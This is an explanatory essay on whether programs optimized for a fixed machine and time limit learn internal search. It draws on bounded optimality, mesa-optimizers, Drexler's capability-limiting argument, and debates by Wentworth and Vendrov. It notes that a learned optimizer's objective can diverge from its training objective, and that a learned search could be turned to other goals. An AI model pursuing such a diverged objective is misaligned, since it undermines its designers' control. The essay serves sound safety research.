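# Internal search learned by programs optimized for fixed hardware

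## Programs built for one machine and one time limit

A designer can build a computer program to perform as well as possible on one particular machine under one particular time limit. In chess, for example, she might want the program that scores the most points on a single desktop computer with ten seconds per move. She writes or trains many candidates, plays them against each other under those conditions, and keeps the winner. She selects only on results, so the winner might look ahead through possible moves and replies, or it might apply ready-made rules to each position without looking ahead. Which kind of program this process tends to produce matters for the safety of AI systems as well as for chess.

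Choosing programs by results alone is ordinary practice. The developers of Stockfish, a chess engine far stronger than any human player, test proposed changes by playing games. Top engines draw nearly all their games against each other, so an accurate comparison typically takes tens of thousands of games. Fishtest, the project's testing system, distributes these games among many computers and ends a test once the difference is statistically significant. Stockfish's developers can at least read the code they are testing, whereas a designer who trains a neural network gets millions of numbers and may know little about them beyond the network's score.

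### The safety motive

A program's budget is the computation and time it may use for one decision, set by its machine and its deadline. Several writers on AI safety have argued that a tight budget could make a capable system less dangerous. Eric Drexler made the case at length in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for the Future of Humanity Institute. He argued that stronger optimization for a task of limited scope narrows a system's range of abilities, contrary to the common assumption that it widens it. An ability the task does not need still uses computation, so an optimization process that penalizes computation will tend to remove it. By this reasoning, an efficient translation program will not contain a route planner. Drexler expected planning for anything outside the task to be among the abilities removed. He added that the penalty need not match the market price of computation,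 since the designer can set it at whatever level produces the desired kind of system.

*Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents* contains a related idea. If thinking uses resources, so does searching for a better strategy, and an agent that has to account for those resources ought to settle for a milder strategy. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* notes that an artificial general intelligence (AGI) built for limited tasks does not have to be as powerful as possible. In principle, its builders could limit its power to what those tasks require, provided they can solve the safety problems this raises.

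A designer who accepts this reasoning might hope for a program whose ability stays tied to the machine and time limit it was built for. Her chess program would play about the same chess on a machine a thousand times faster, only sooner, and it would be useless for planning a delivery route.

A program that runs a general search would defeat this aim. The same version of Stockfish, an ordinary chess engine, plays stronger when it can search more positions per second. If the contest on the slow computer had selected a program like that without the designer noticing, only the slow computer would be limiting its ability. And if the search could accept goals other than winning at chess, a faster machine would make it better at those as well. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) use the term "unintended optimization"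 for the general problem, in which training produces a system that runs a powerful optimization procedure even though its programmers never meant it to. They wrote that the conditions that lead to this were very poorly understood.

### Bounded optimality

Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, used the term "bounded-optimal" for the program that would win the designer's contest if she could test every candidate. They defined it as follows.

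An agent program *l* takes the agent's perceptions as input and keeps an internal state. A machine M runs the program one time step at a time. Each step updates the internal state and outputs an action, which may be no action if the program is still computing. M can run only a finite set of programs. Running *l* on M produces a behaviour, which is a rule for which action follows each history of perceptions. A behaviour is feasible for M if at least one program that M can run produces it. Feasibility is stricter than computability because it requires the program to return an answer on time, not just eventually.

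To score programs, the designer fixes a set of environments E, with a probability for each, and a utility function that assigns a number to every course of events. V(*l*, M, E) is the utility that program *l* earns on average when it runs on machine M in those environments. Then:

bounded-optimal program = argmax over programs *l* of V(*l*, M, E)

Here "argmax" means the choice that makes the value largest, and *l* ranges over the programs that M can run. The older standard in economics and philosophy is perfect rationality, which ranges over all behaviours *f*, feasible or not:

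perfectly rational behaviour = argmax over behaviours *f* of V(*f*, E)

The second formula does not include the machine, so it can call for behavior that no program on a real machine can produce. In chess under tournament rules, a perfectly rational player would make whatever moves maximize its expected points. Someone could write a program that searches every line of play to the end of the game and returns the best move, but on a real computer it would run out of time and lose. Russell and Subramanian concluded that no possible program on a standard personal computer plays perfectly rational tournament chess. A bounded-optimal program must exist, however, because the number of programs a computer can hold is finite. With 8 megabytes of program memory, that number is 2^(2^26), which has about twenty million digits. Few of these programs play legal chess, but at least one will have the best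 expected score under tournament conditions.

Russell (2017), in *Defining Intelligence*, described the idea as a way to define intelligence so that the problem has a solution. He argued that it makes no sense to ask which action is rational for a bounded system if working out the answer is impossible. One can only ask which program would make the system do best on average. The unbounded ideal still serves as a theoretical reference point. The agent AIXI considers every computable environment, gives more weight to those with short descriptions, and maximizes its expected reward across all of them with no penalty for computation. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) contrasts AIXI with agents that can do only a limited amount of work, and credits research on bounded optimality with studying which computations such an agent should carry out.

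### The fixed-deadline theorem

Finding the bounded-optimal program for chess is infeasible in practice, so Russell and Subramanian proved their results for a much simpler problem. Their agent faces a series of separate decisions and has a collection of decision procedures, each of which recommends an action. A procedure's only properties are its run time and its quality, which is the expected reward from following its recommendation. The designer puts procedures into a program, and the machine runs them one after another. At the deadline, it takes the action recommended by the highest-quality procedure that has finished.

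The theorem for a deadline known in advance is that a bounded-optimal program consists of the single procedure with the highest quality among those that finish in time. Russell and Subramanian's examples use three procedures, which have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 and take 2, 5 and 7 seconds respectively.

| Deadline | Procedures that can finish | Procedure to install | Expected quality |
|---|---|---|---|
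| 1 second | none | none | 0 |
| 4 seconds | (0.2, 2) | (0.2, 2) | 0.2 |
| 6 seconds | (0.2, 2) and (0.5, 5) | (0.5, 5) | 0.5 |
| 8 seconds | all three | (0.7, 7) | 0.7 |

Running a quick procedure first as insurance does not help. With 6 seconds available, running the two-second procedure and then the five-second one would take 7 seconds, so the agent would be left with the quick procedure's answer, which has a quality of 0.2.

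When the deadline is uncertain, a program does better if it has a rough answer early and a better one later. Russell and Subramanian simulated a mail-sorting machine in which letters arrive at random intervals and the machine must deal with each letter before the next one comes. At the best arrival rate, about six letters a minute, a well-chosen sequence of neural networks did about 7 percent better than the best single network, with no extra hardware. A fixed deadline offers no such advantage, because actions taken after it add nothing to the score. Two programs that behave the same way up to the deadline therefore get the same score, even if they would use an extra minute differently.

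Russell and Subramanian's model treats each decision procedure as "a black box" with a fixed run time and a fixed quality, which is why the table seems to support the safety hope. In the model, the program chosen for a 6-second deadline has a quality of 0.5, and would still have a quality of 0.5 if it ran for an hour. Performance improves at 8 seconds because the designer installs a different procedure. But the pair (0.5, 5) could describe either a long list of rules that takes five seconds to work through or a search that was cut off after five seconds and would have found a better answer after ten. The theorem applies equally to both, so it doesn't show whether the chosen program searches internally.

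Russell and Subramanian deliberately defined bounded optimality by an agent's actions alone, leaving open whether any thinking lay behind them. The utility function belongs to the designer, and the program may or may not contain a copy of it. They also showed that a learning method can produce a program whose score falls short of the bounded-optimal program's by no more than a limited amount, but this result also leaves open how the learned program works.

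### Inside the black box

Hubinger and colleagues drew a distinction that the 1995 model leaves out. In their account, whether a system is an optimizer depends on the algorithm it runs and cannot be determined from its behaviour. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but optimizes nothing. The person who chose that design from the possible ones did the optimizing. In machine learning, the selecting is usually done by gradient descent, which adjusts a network's numbers little by little to improve its score. The *base optimizer* is their term for whatever does the selecting, and the *learned algorithm* is their term for what the selected program does when it runs. The chess designer comparing candidates by hand is also a base optimizer.

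A learned algorithm may consist of *heuristics*, fixed rules that map a situation to an action without comparing alternatives at the time. "Recapture when the opponent takes a piece" is a heuristic. Or it may carry out an *internal search*: it considers several candidate actions or plans, scores them and picks among them. (When the learned algorithm searches for whatever scores well on an objective it represents, Hubinger and colleagues call it a mesa-optimizer.)

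The chess engine Stockfish is an example of a program whose programmers wrote its search by hand. It tries its own moves, then the opponent's replies, scores each resulting position, and looks for the move that leaves it best off against the opponent's strongest reply. It repeats this process one half-move deeper each time until time runs out. An exhaustive search would stall at a depth of 8 or perhaps 10 half-moves, even at millions of positions per second, so Stockfish discards most branches early, using rules about which moves look unpromising. At a depth of 50, it follows an average of about 1.5 moves per half-move, out of the 20 to 40 usually available. These pruning rules are heuristics, and any good search with limited computation uses many of them, so the division between the two kinds of program is less clean than the definitions suggest.

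Programs with no hand-written search can also play chess very well. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained a network of 270 million parameters to predict the scores that Stockfish gives to moves. It reached a rating of 2895 in fast online games against humans, which is grandmaster level. The code around the network uses it to score every legal move and plays the one with the highest score, but doesn't follow any line of play past the first move. The rating doesn't show whether the network follows longer lines internally.

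The same researchers ran a tournament among engines, on a rating scale that is not comparable with the online one. Leela Chess Zero, an engine that combines a neural network with a search, scored 2292 when it played straight from the network's move preferences and 2858 when it also ran 400 search simulations per move. The searching version used far more computation, so the result does not show which approach plays better with equal computation. Stockfish was tested in two ways that took roughly equal time. It scored 2711 with 50 milliseconds for each legal move separately, about 1.5 seconds in all, and 2935 with a single allowance of 1.5 seconds for the whole position, probably because it could then stop spending time on bad moves. Russell stressed in 2017 that a player with limited time has to work out what is worth thinking about.

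A network's architecture limits the kind of search it could contain. A *fixed-depth network* passes each input once through a set number of layers, so any search inside it has to fit into those layers. The largest network that Ruoss and colleagues trained has 16 layers. A faster computer runs the same 16 layers and returns the same answer sooner. A *recurrent network* applies the same layers repeatedly and carries a memory from one step to the next. Its user can let it run for extra steps before it has to act, so a search inside it could continue.

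### Three questions about the winner

The safety hope can fail in more than one way, and a program may pass one test while failing another.

Whether selection under a fixed budget produces internal search may depend on how much planning the task needs. Drexler's argument gives a reason to expect such selection to remove planning the task does not need, but it does not follow that selection would also remove planning the task does need. Chess seems to need a good deal of planning.

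If an optimized program does learn to search, its search may not improve with more time. Stockfish's search does, because its programmers wrote it to keep deepening until time runs out. But a base optimizer that scores programs only at ten seconds per move does not directly select for a search that would still be making progress at twenty. The learned search might stall, or even give worse answers, when it runs for longer than it did in testing.

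A *general-purpose search* accepts many different goals or problems and returns a plan for each. Many powerful searches are narrower. The official version of Stockfish plays standard chess and a few variants with shuffled starting positions, but other variants require modified copies of the program. Russell criticized game-playing algorithms in general for this narrowness, since one built for two players fails with three, and adding dice requires yet another algorithm. A learned chess search this narrow would play better on a faster computer, but it still couldn't do other tasks.

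## The case that a fixed budget still favours internal search

A fixed budget limits how much a program can compute before each decision, but not how it uses that computation. Writers who expect training to produce internal search argue that comparing plans is often a good use of it, because training cannot prepare a program for every situation it will meet.

### From optimization daemons to mesa-optimizers

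Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment, argued in Arbital's *Optimization daemons*, which probably dates from 2016, that a system optimized hard enough may become an optimizer itself. He called the new optimizer a daemon of the process that produced it. LessWrong Wiki's *Optimization daemons* traces a version of the idea to a 2003 mailing-list message by Wei Dai, a computer engineer.

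His main example was natural selection. It favoured DNA that got copied, and in one case this led to brains that could plan. For a long time, the goals of those brains matched reproductive success fairly well. Then people began sharing ideas, their abilities grew quickly, and the match became unreliable. In the essay *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky pointed out that natural selection works only through actual consequences, whereas people can imagine consequences. Selection removes a bad trait after the organisms that carry it have failed to reproduce, but a person can think through a bad plan and drop it before acting on it.

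Arbital also describes conditions under which daemons should not appear, such as optimization too weak to produce one or a space of possible programs too restricted to contain one. Yudkowsky thought that three-layer networks without recurrence and with fewer than a trillion neurons were probably safe in this way. A small enough machine would presumably be safe too, so the argument over fixed budgets is partly about how small the machine would have to be.

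Hubinger and colleagues dropped the word "daemon" because it made the system sound like a person. Their replacement, *mesa-optimizer*, uses "mesa" as the opposite of "meta". The objective that guides a mesa-optimizer's search is its mesa-objective, and the score that the base optimizer uses to select programs is the base objective. The two can differ. For example, evolution selected people for passing on their genes, yet many people decide not to have children. A mesa-optimizer is the network itself, when the algorithm it runs is a search, and not a small agent inside the network.

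Human evolution shows that selection on results can produce internal search, but it is weaker evidence of how often this happens. Hubinger and colleagues offered it only as an analogy and, to some extent, an existence proof. They also noted that gradient descent lacks a pressure towards compact design that evolution has. Evolution selects DNA, and a short stretch of DNA has to specify a large brain, whereas gradient descent sets each number in a network directly.

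Human behaviour suggests how a machine with limited computing power could still use search. Evan Hubinger said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that it would be computationally intractable for a person to run a massive search before moving each muscle. People may instead act on heuristics most of the time and use careful planning to change those heuristics. A chess program could similarly answer obvious threats with a rule and search only in difficult positions.

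### Preparing for every situation or solving the one at hand

Hubinger and colleagues accepted that selection does not favour search on some tasks. For example, a few simple rules are enough to play perfect tic-tac-toe. Chess is harder to cover with simple rules because its positions are so varied. A chess heuristic has to give good results across all the positions it applies to, whereas a search only has to find a good move in the position on the board. A search can also respond to an unfamiliar position immediately, but a bad rule improves only when the base optimizer later changes the program.

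They turned this into a small mathematical model, which measures optimization in bits. One bit cuts the set of remaining candidates in half, so picking the best of 256 candidates takes eight bits. The symbols are:

- N is the number of different situations the program may face. Each needs a completely different policy, meaning a different way of acting.
- P is the total optimization, in bits, that the base optimizer can apply. It is roughly proportional to the number of training steps.
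- x is the number of bits of optimization that the learned algorithm applies to its current situation when it runs.
- f(x) is the part of P that the base optimizer has to spend to produce a program capable of x bits of search.

The base optimizer uses what is left, P − f(x), to tune the program's behaviour directly. It has to divide this tuning among all N situations, so each one gets (P − f(x))/N. The search doesn't have to divide its effort, because it runs afresh in each situation and contributes all x bits there. The best amount of search, x*, is therefore:

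x* = argmax over x of [(P − f(x))/N + x], with f(x) no larger than P

Hubinger and colleagues left f unspecified. As an example, let f(x) = x², so each additional bit of search takes more bits to build than the last, and let P = 1,000. With 10 situations and no search, each situation gets 100 bits of tuning. Building 5 bits of search uses 25 bits, which leaves 97.5 bits of tuning per situation and a total of 102.5. The gain is small because the base optimizer can already tune the program quite thoroughly for ten situations. With 50 situations, tuning alone provides only 20 bits each, and using 625 of the 1,000 bits to build a search gives a higher total.

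| Situations (N) | Limit on x set by the machine | Best amount of search (x*) | Total bits per situation | Total without search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | none | 5 | 102.5 | 100 |
| 50 | none | 25 | 32.5 | 20 |
| 50 | 8 | 8 | 26.7 | 20 |
| 100 | 8 | 8 | 17.4 | 10 |

The last two rows describe a fixed budget. Hubinger and colleagues mentioned in a footnote that a program's limited computing power caps x. If the machine allows at most 8 bits, the best program for 50 situations uses all 8 and still beats the program that doesn't search. With 100 situations, search supplies nearly half the total. In this model, the budget limits the amount of search without removing it.

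### Where the model is weak

That conclusion depends heavily on the choice of f. With f(x) = x², a little search takes very few bits to build. If any useful search instead required at least 500 bits, f(x) would be 500 + x² for any x above zero. On the machine that allows 8 bits, a searching program for 50 situations would then total 16.7 bits per situation, less than the 20 available without search. Search would help only with more than about 70 situations. A tight budget can therefore rule search out if even a little search takes many bits to build, because the machine is too slow to search enough to make up for them.

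A more serious weakness is that the model accounts for the base optimizer's work in building the search but not for the machine's work in running it. On a real computer with ten seconds per move, comparing plans leaves the program less time to work through a larger set of rules. One way to include this effect is to suppose that every bit of search displaces *c* bits of benefit from heuristics. With f(x) = x² again, 50 situations and no limit on x, a value of *c* = 0.5 halves the best amount of search, from 25 bits to 12.5, and lowers the total from 32.5 to 23.1. If *c* is 1 or more, the best program doesn't search at all. Without some estimate of *c*, the model can't show what a fixed budget favours.

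The assumption that every situation needs a completely different policy also favours search. In chess, a rule about recapturing pieces works in many positions, so the base optimizer doesn't have to divide its effort by the number of positions. A reader commenting on the forum version of the paper by Hubinger and colleagues objected to another assumption, that f(x) doesn't depend on the environment. An efficient search needs knowledge of its subject, which the base optimizer has to put in. Some problems that are very hard in general become easy when they have a special structure, but only for an algorithm that exploits it. The reply was that environments probably differ more in how much optimization they need than in how hard it is to build a search that provides it. The reader had the opposite intuition, and neither side had measurements.

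The same reader noted that search generalizes well only if the program can identify its options, predict their results, and evaluate those results. Programmers usually give chess programs the rules, so the programs can compute exactly which position follows each move. A program that has to learn how its world works may search using mistaken predictions, which would make its x bits worth less than they are in the model.

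The model is about right for some tasks. Another commenter proposed a game built on SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles text in a fixed but practically unpredictable way. In the one-player version, the player starts with a random string. On each turn the player adds either A or B, and the function scrambles the result to produce the next string. The player wins if the first binary digit is 1 after ten turns. Since nobody knows a shortcut for predicting the result, a player who relies on rules of thumb should win about half the time. A player who can try out ten sequences of moves before starting should win about 99.9 percent of the time, so search is worthwhile here even on a very small budget. The reader who favoured heuristics agreed that they would fail at this game, and limited the claim to "realistic" tasks, a category the reader couldn't yet define.

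Hubinger and colleagues used chess as their main realistic example. They suspected that a network trained to play chess well without a hand-written search would have to learn something like a tree search internally. At the time, in 2019, the best programs for chess, Go and shogi combined learned heuristics with a hand-written search. Ruoss and colleagues have since trained a network that reaches grandmaster level in fast chess games without one, so researchers can test the prediction by looking inside such a network for signs of look-ahead.

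### Search as a compact program

The generalization argument is about the base optimizer's limited effort. Hubinger and colleagues gave a second argument, about program size. Base optimizers tend to prefer simple learned algorithms, and a search can be a very compact way to produce complicated behaviour.

Their example is a program that has to find its way through one long maze. It could store the whole route as a list of turns. If the route has 10,000 two-way junctions and the turns follow no pattern, the list takes 10,000 bits. A general maze-solving routine takes perhaps a few thousand bits, however long the maze is. A base optimizer that favours the shortest successful program might therefore select the routine, which can solve every maze, even though the training task contained only one. This argument is more troubling for the designer than the generalization argument because it applies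 even when the task isn't varied.

On AXRP, Hubinger described a search as smaller but slower than a lookup table that gives the same answers. The table is fast because the program only has to find the right entry, but it is enormous because every answer has to be written down in advance. Programmers routinely trade space for speed in this way when they store the results of a calculation to avoid repeating it.

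A fixed machine limits both memory and time, so the kind of program it favours depends on which runs out first. Russell and Subramanian's example computer had 8 megabytes of program memory. At one byte per entry, a lookup table on it could cover about eight million chess positions. The number of possible positions can exceed that within a few moves, so the program needs some form of compression. But heuristics compress too, since one rule can replace millions of entries, and the maze example doesn't compare a search with a good set of rules. Hubinger admitted on the podcast that he had no strong results on how simple a search is when encoded in network weights.

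*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) tests part of the argument, namely whether training favours compact general procedures over memorized answers. The researchers trained small transformers, the kind of network used in language models, on collections of related tasks. In one experiment, each task was an urn with its own mixture of balls. The network saw a series of balls drawn from one urn and had to predict the next. It could memorize the urns used in training and work out which one it was facing, or it could count how often each kind of ball had been drawn, which works for any urn.

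Networks trained on few urns behaved as if they had memorized them, while those trained on many behaved as if they were counting. Wurgaft and colleagues explained this pattern as a trade-off between accuracy and complexity. Memorizing gives better predictions on the training urns, but it becomes more complex as the number of urns grows, while counting does not. They estimated each strategy's complexity by compressing its code and data with ordinary software. Their formula, which had three fitted parameters, closely matched the networks' predictions in the urn experiment and two other kinds of task. At intermediate numbers of urns, the networks counted early in training and switched to memorizing later, as evidence for the more accurate strategy built up.

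This supports the claim that training can favour a short general procedure, although counting balls isn't a search. Other experiments suggest that simplicity is a less reliable guide to generality. *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (2026) reports on two-layer transformers that learned either a one-stage or a two-stage solution to the same task, depending on their random starting weights. The simpler solution coped better with lists longer than those used in training when the task was to find the smallest number, but the more complex solution coped better when the task was to sort the list. Training that favoured simple algorithms would therefore have produced the less general way of sorting.

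### Wentworth's argument from reusable search

A common reason to doubt that a limited program would search is that search seems so wasteful. John Wentworth (2022), in *What's General-Purpose Search*, argued that the doubters have the wrong kind of search in mind. They imagine a program that generates complete plans and throws out the bad ones, which he calls "babble and prune". People rarely plan like this. Someone planning a trip to the grocery store starts with the tightest constraint, perhaps a full calendar, and finds a free hour. Then they choose a shop near wherever they will be at that time, without ever listing all the possible trips.

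Splitting a problem into parts can greatly reduce the computation that search needs. A plan with 20 steps and 10 options at each step has 10^20 possible versions. If the planner has suitable intermediate points, it can split the problem into ten parts of two steps each and check only 100 versions of each part, or 1,000 in all. Finding good intermediate points also takes computation, but the example shows why the number of possible plans is a poor guide to how much computation search needs.

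Wentworth calls a general-purpose search retargetable because giving it a different goal produces a different plan. His main argument is that this property is useful for breaking problems into parts. To find a route from Los Angeles to Seattle, a route planner can first look for routes from Los Angeles to San Francisco or Sacramento. Each is another route-finding problem, so the planner can reuse the same procedure with new endpoints. A program with a separate procedure for every subproblem would be much larger.

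An efficient search also needs heuristics to decide where to look, and Wentworth gave two reasons why these need not tie it to a single task. First, a program can generate new heuristics by a general method. It ignores most of a problem's constraints, solves the easier problem that remains, and uses the answer as a guide. If a maze had no walls, for instance, the shortest path would be a straight line, so straight-line distance to the exit is a sensible guide to which passages to try first. Second, heuristics often depend on the environment more than on the goal. Someone with very little free time does well to look for a free hour first, whether they are planning a meeting, a workout or a trip to the cinema.

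For the chess designer, this means that a program selected only for winning might contain a search that accepts many goals within chess. It could look for a way to win the queen, then a way to trap her, then a way to remove the piece that defends her escape square. The argument gives less reason to expect the search to accept goals from outside chess, such as planning a delivery route. Recursion makes it useful for a search to handle the subproblems that arise in its task, and route planning does not arise in chess. A designer who trains one program on many kinds of work has more reason for concern.

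Oliver Sourbut, one of Wentworth's readers, thought that Wentworth defined general-purpose search too broadly, by its inputs and outputs. Standard formulas for fitting a line to data accept any set of numbers and calculate the best fit directly, without comparing alternatives. A program could meet Wentworth's definition in this way without containing an internal search.

Ivan Vendrov raised the other difficulty. He had argued in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* that search uses up computation a better policy could use. He wrote that Wentworth's post had moved him substantially towards expecting efficient forms of search to emerge, mainly because of the general methods for producing heuristics. But he thought the argument from recursion applied only to recurrent networks, which can reuse the same layers for each subproblem. A fixed-depth network would need a fresh copy of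 the search in later layers. He still rejected the compression argument, arguing that training with a common penalty on large weights favours networks with small weights rather than short programs. Lucius Bushnaq replied that he had some mathematics suggesting the two might be closely related.

### Conditions that make internal search more or less likely

Hubinger said on AXRP that the more computation a program has when it runs, the more likely it is to be a mesa-optimizer. In their 2019 paper, he and his co-authors expected a penalty on running time to make mesa-optimizers less likely. Several other conditions in the paper have little to do with the machine's speed, so fixing the budget alone leaves them unchanged.

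Hubinger and colleagues treat the variety of the task as the most important of these factors. They suggested keeping tasks narrow and building many separate AI services, which is close to Drexler's proposal. A chess program's task is narrow in one sense, but the positions it faces are extremely varied, and slowing its computer down doesn't reduce that variety. Variety also had a large effect in the experiments on memorizing. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) estimates that in one set-up, a network trained on more than about 7,000 tasks would settle on a general solution and never go on to memorize. The reason for this effect is less clear. According to *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026), it also appears in models that learn no internal features of their own, largely because a bigger collection of tasks has more regular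 statistics. A varied task can therefore produce general behaviour without producing anything as elaborate as a search.

Tasks that involve people may also favour internal search. People plan, so a program that has to predict them may need some machinery for planning, which it could then use for its own decisions. Hubinger and colleagues extended this argument to tasks where people only generated the training data. Chess would be such a task for a program trained on human games, whatever hardware it runs on.

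Memory between steps makes search easier, because a program that saves intermediate results can continue a long calculation later. This weakens a time limit on each decision. A chess program with ten seconds per move could build on its analysis from the previous move, so the move it plays would reflect far more than ten seconds of work. To enforce the limit, a designer would have to clear the program's memory after every move, which would probably weaken its play.

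A program's capacity, meaning the range of algorithms it can represent, has two opposing effects on whether it learns search. Hubinger and colleagues expected a larger range to make search easier to find because it is more likely to include a search algorithm. But they also expected a small program to be under more pressure to compress. Wurgaft and colleagues found evidence of this pressure in networks of different widths, where narrower networks memorized less and relied more on the general procedure. Reducing memory to keep a program simple could therefore favour a compact search, provided the program still has room for one.

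Gradient descent may not find an internal search even when one would score best, because it improves a network in small steps and half a search may be no better than none. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) tested this directly by training small transformers to find connections in graphs, which are networks of points joined by lines. With the right training examples, they learned to do it. For every starting point, each layer extended the set of points identified as reachable, so that set could grow exponentially with the number of layers. But the transformers had more trouble learning the task as the graphs became larger, and adding parameters didn't solve the problem. This difficulty gives a designer who uses gradient descent more protection against internal search than one who writes candidate programs by hand, since a programmer can add a complete search all at once.

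A designer can also write a search into the program by hand. Hubinger and colleagues thought this would reduce the benefit of learning another one. It would also let the designer see the search and control how long it runs. But the program would then play better on a faster computer, which the designer was trying to avoid. Hubinger said on the AXRP podcast that the learned parts might still develop their own search if the hand-written one was the wrong kind for the task.

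Anyone who wants the strongest program for their machine may find it hard to do without a hand-written search. One reader doubted that chess requires a learned search but still thought that a small hand-written one would improve any set of heuristics. On this view, the best program at any level of computing power is a large collection of learned heuristics with a small search on top.

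## The case that a fixed budget favours heuristics

Whether a program on a fixed budget should search depends on what else it could do with the same computation. In *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (August 2022), Ivan Vendrov argued that there is usually a better use for that computation. If we add a runtime penalty *c* for each bit of search to the model of Hubinger and colleagues, his claim is that *c* is usually high.

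### Short programs and cheap programs

In the argument that search is a compact way to produce complicated behaviour, "compact" refers to description length, the length of the shortest text that specifies a program in some programming language. This measure ignores running time. Vendrov's extreme example is bogosort, which shuffles a list at random until it is in order. It is probably about the shortest sorting program possible. Sorting 10 different items takes about 3.6 million shuffles on average. With 20 items, a computer that made a billion shuffles per second would need about 77 years.

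Human programmers prefer short programs because their own time usually costs more than the computer's. Vendrov suggested that a programmer in effect looks for the shortest program that solves the problem exactly, and that this program is usually a search with a simple objective. Gradient descent instead works within a fixed computing budget. Vendrov described a typical network as a computation with at most 50 sequential steps, 100 million multiply-and-add operations per step, and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results. Training adjusts the network's parameters to give the best approximate answers possible within those limits.

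The network has 5 billion operations whether or not it searches, so a shorter program saves no computation. Any operations it uses to compare candidates are unavailable for a better direct policy. Vendrov thought any bias gradient descent had toward short programs was far too weak to outweigh this. He thought the trained network might well be "a diffuse bundle of heuristics", or something else that people have no good intuitions about.

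He also offered some evidence that trained networks aren't equivalent to short programs. If GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, had a short description, engineers should be able to train a copy with 10 to 100 times fewer parameters. But he wrote in 2022 that performance dropped dramatically once engineers had shrunk a model to about half its size. Lucius Bushnaq replied that half was already a lot of spare capacity. He added that the spare capacity might be spread across all the parameters, in which case deleting some of them wouldn't remove it.

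Vendrov's argument is about gradient descent. It is less reassuring when the base optimizer is a person, because a designer who writes candidate programs by hand again favours short ones. Vendrov speculated that a network trained end to end might be safer than an AI that writes C code to solve a given problem, because the AI's code would be biased toward explicit search, as human programmers' code is.

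### What a million operations can buy

Suppose a chess program has a million operations for each move. It could use them all in one call to a large evaluator that chooses a move directly, or make 1,000 calls to a small evaluator that uses 1,000 operations each time. If every position has 30 legal moves, there are 30 positions after the program's own move and 900 after the opponent's reply. Scoring all 930 takes nearly all the calls, so the program can search about two half-moves ahead with the small evaluator. This search is the better option only if it chooses stronger moves than one call to the evaluator that is 1,000 times larger.

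| Half-moves ahead | Positions to score | Operations available for each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 | 30 | about 33,000 |
| 2 | 930 | about 1,075 |
| 3 | 27,930 | about 36 |
| 4 | 837,930 | about 1 |

Each extra half-move shrinks the evaluator by a factor of about 30. At three half-moves, it has barely enough operations to count the pieces.

Search has the advantage when a position depends on one concrete reply. If the opponent can take the queen, a program that looks ahead can detect the loss by counting pieces after the capture, whereas a program that doesn't has to recognize the danger beforehand. But a large evaluator can recognize many patterns, some of which concern events well beyond the next two half-moves. It might detect that the opponent will trap and win a bishop in five moves, which a small evaluator would miss. The better choice therefore depends on how much an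 evaluator improves as it grows. If a thousand operations are enough to assess most of what matters in a position, the rest of the budget is better used for looking ahead.

The table also applies only to a program that examines every legal move. If the program examined about 1.5 moves per half-move, as Stockfish does on average, 1,000 positions would be enough to search 14 half-moves ahead. That depth is too optimistic for such a small search, and the program also needs knowledge and computation to decide which moves to skip. Still, good heuristics can greatly reduce the computation that search needs, so a strong case against exhaustive search has less force against search in general.

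The evaluator with a million operations could use them to run a thousand small evaluations internally, so apart from some bookkeeping, the best program of that size is at least as good as the explicit search. Vendrov claims that gradient descent would find a better use for the operations.

### How much fits into one pass

A fixed-depth network limits how many steps can run in sequence, as well as the total number of operations, because a step that needs another's result has to happen in a later layer. A procedure with too many steps in sequence can't run in a single pass, even if it is very simple to describe. *Searching for Search* (2022), from the AI company Conjecture, gives this as a reason to doubt that transformers search.

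A search that needs its evaluation function at several successive stages needs a separately learned copy for each stage. The same essay points out that the search then loses much of the compactness that was supposed to make it attractive. But a transformer applies each layer to every part of its input at once, so it can run copies of a procedure in parallel more easily than in sequence.

Complexity theorists study this limit by treating one pass as a circuit of logic gates. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) survey the results in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*. The most important class of problems is TC⁰. A problem is in TC⁰ if a circuit of "and", "or", "not" and "majority" gates can solve it with a fixed number of layers, however long the input, and a number of gates that grows only polynomially with the input's length. A transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems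 in TC⁰, as long as the precision of its numbers grows no faster than the logarithm of the input's length. Wider layers don't help, according to *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026), if the width also grows only polynomially.

Theorists believe TC⁰ leaves out many of the problems a computer can solve in polynomial time, but as of August 2026 nobody had proved that it leaves out any. *On the Computational Complexity of Structural Generalization* (2026) notes that, under the standard assumption, a fixed-depth transformer can't evaluate trees in general. A game tree is one example. A position is won if at least one move leaves the opponent without a good reply, so each half-move adds a layer of "or" or "and". Looking two half-moves ahead adds only two such layers, and a wide enough network could score all the final positions at once. The theory rules out searches that have to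 go deeper as the problem grows.

He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, measured how networks perform when a task requires more depth than they have. In one experiment, each input was a series of rearrangements of five objects, and the network had to give the combined result. Small transformers that wrote down the running result after each rearrangement solved series of every length tested, from 8 to 128. Those that had to answer in one pass did well on short series but fell to chance on longer ones, which was less than 2 percent because there were 60 possible answers. Adding layers let them handle longer series before they failed.

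These limits matter less when the input has a fixed size, and a chessboard has only 64 squares. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) calculated how many layers are enough for particular tasks. A transformer can work out which points are connected in any graph of up to 128 points with 32 layers, and up to 2.1 billion points with 80. Within that range, every two extra layers double the size of the graph. A chess search probably gains less from extra layers, because the number of positions grows about thirtyfold with each half-move and the network would run out of room to score them in parallel.

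### Training when the task exceeds the budget

A network that has room for a general procedure may still learn a heuristic. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) also used the task of deciding which points in a graph are connected. They found that which of the two a network learns can depend on how the training problems compare with its depth. In a simplified transformer, each layer triples the distance over which the network can follow links, so L layers can handle paths of up to 3^L links (9 for two layers, 27 for three).

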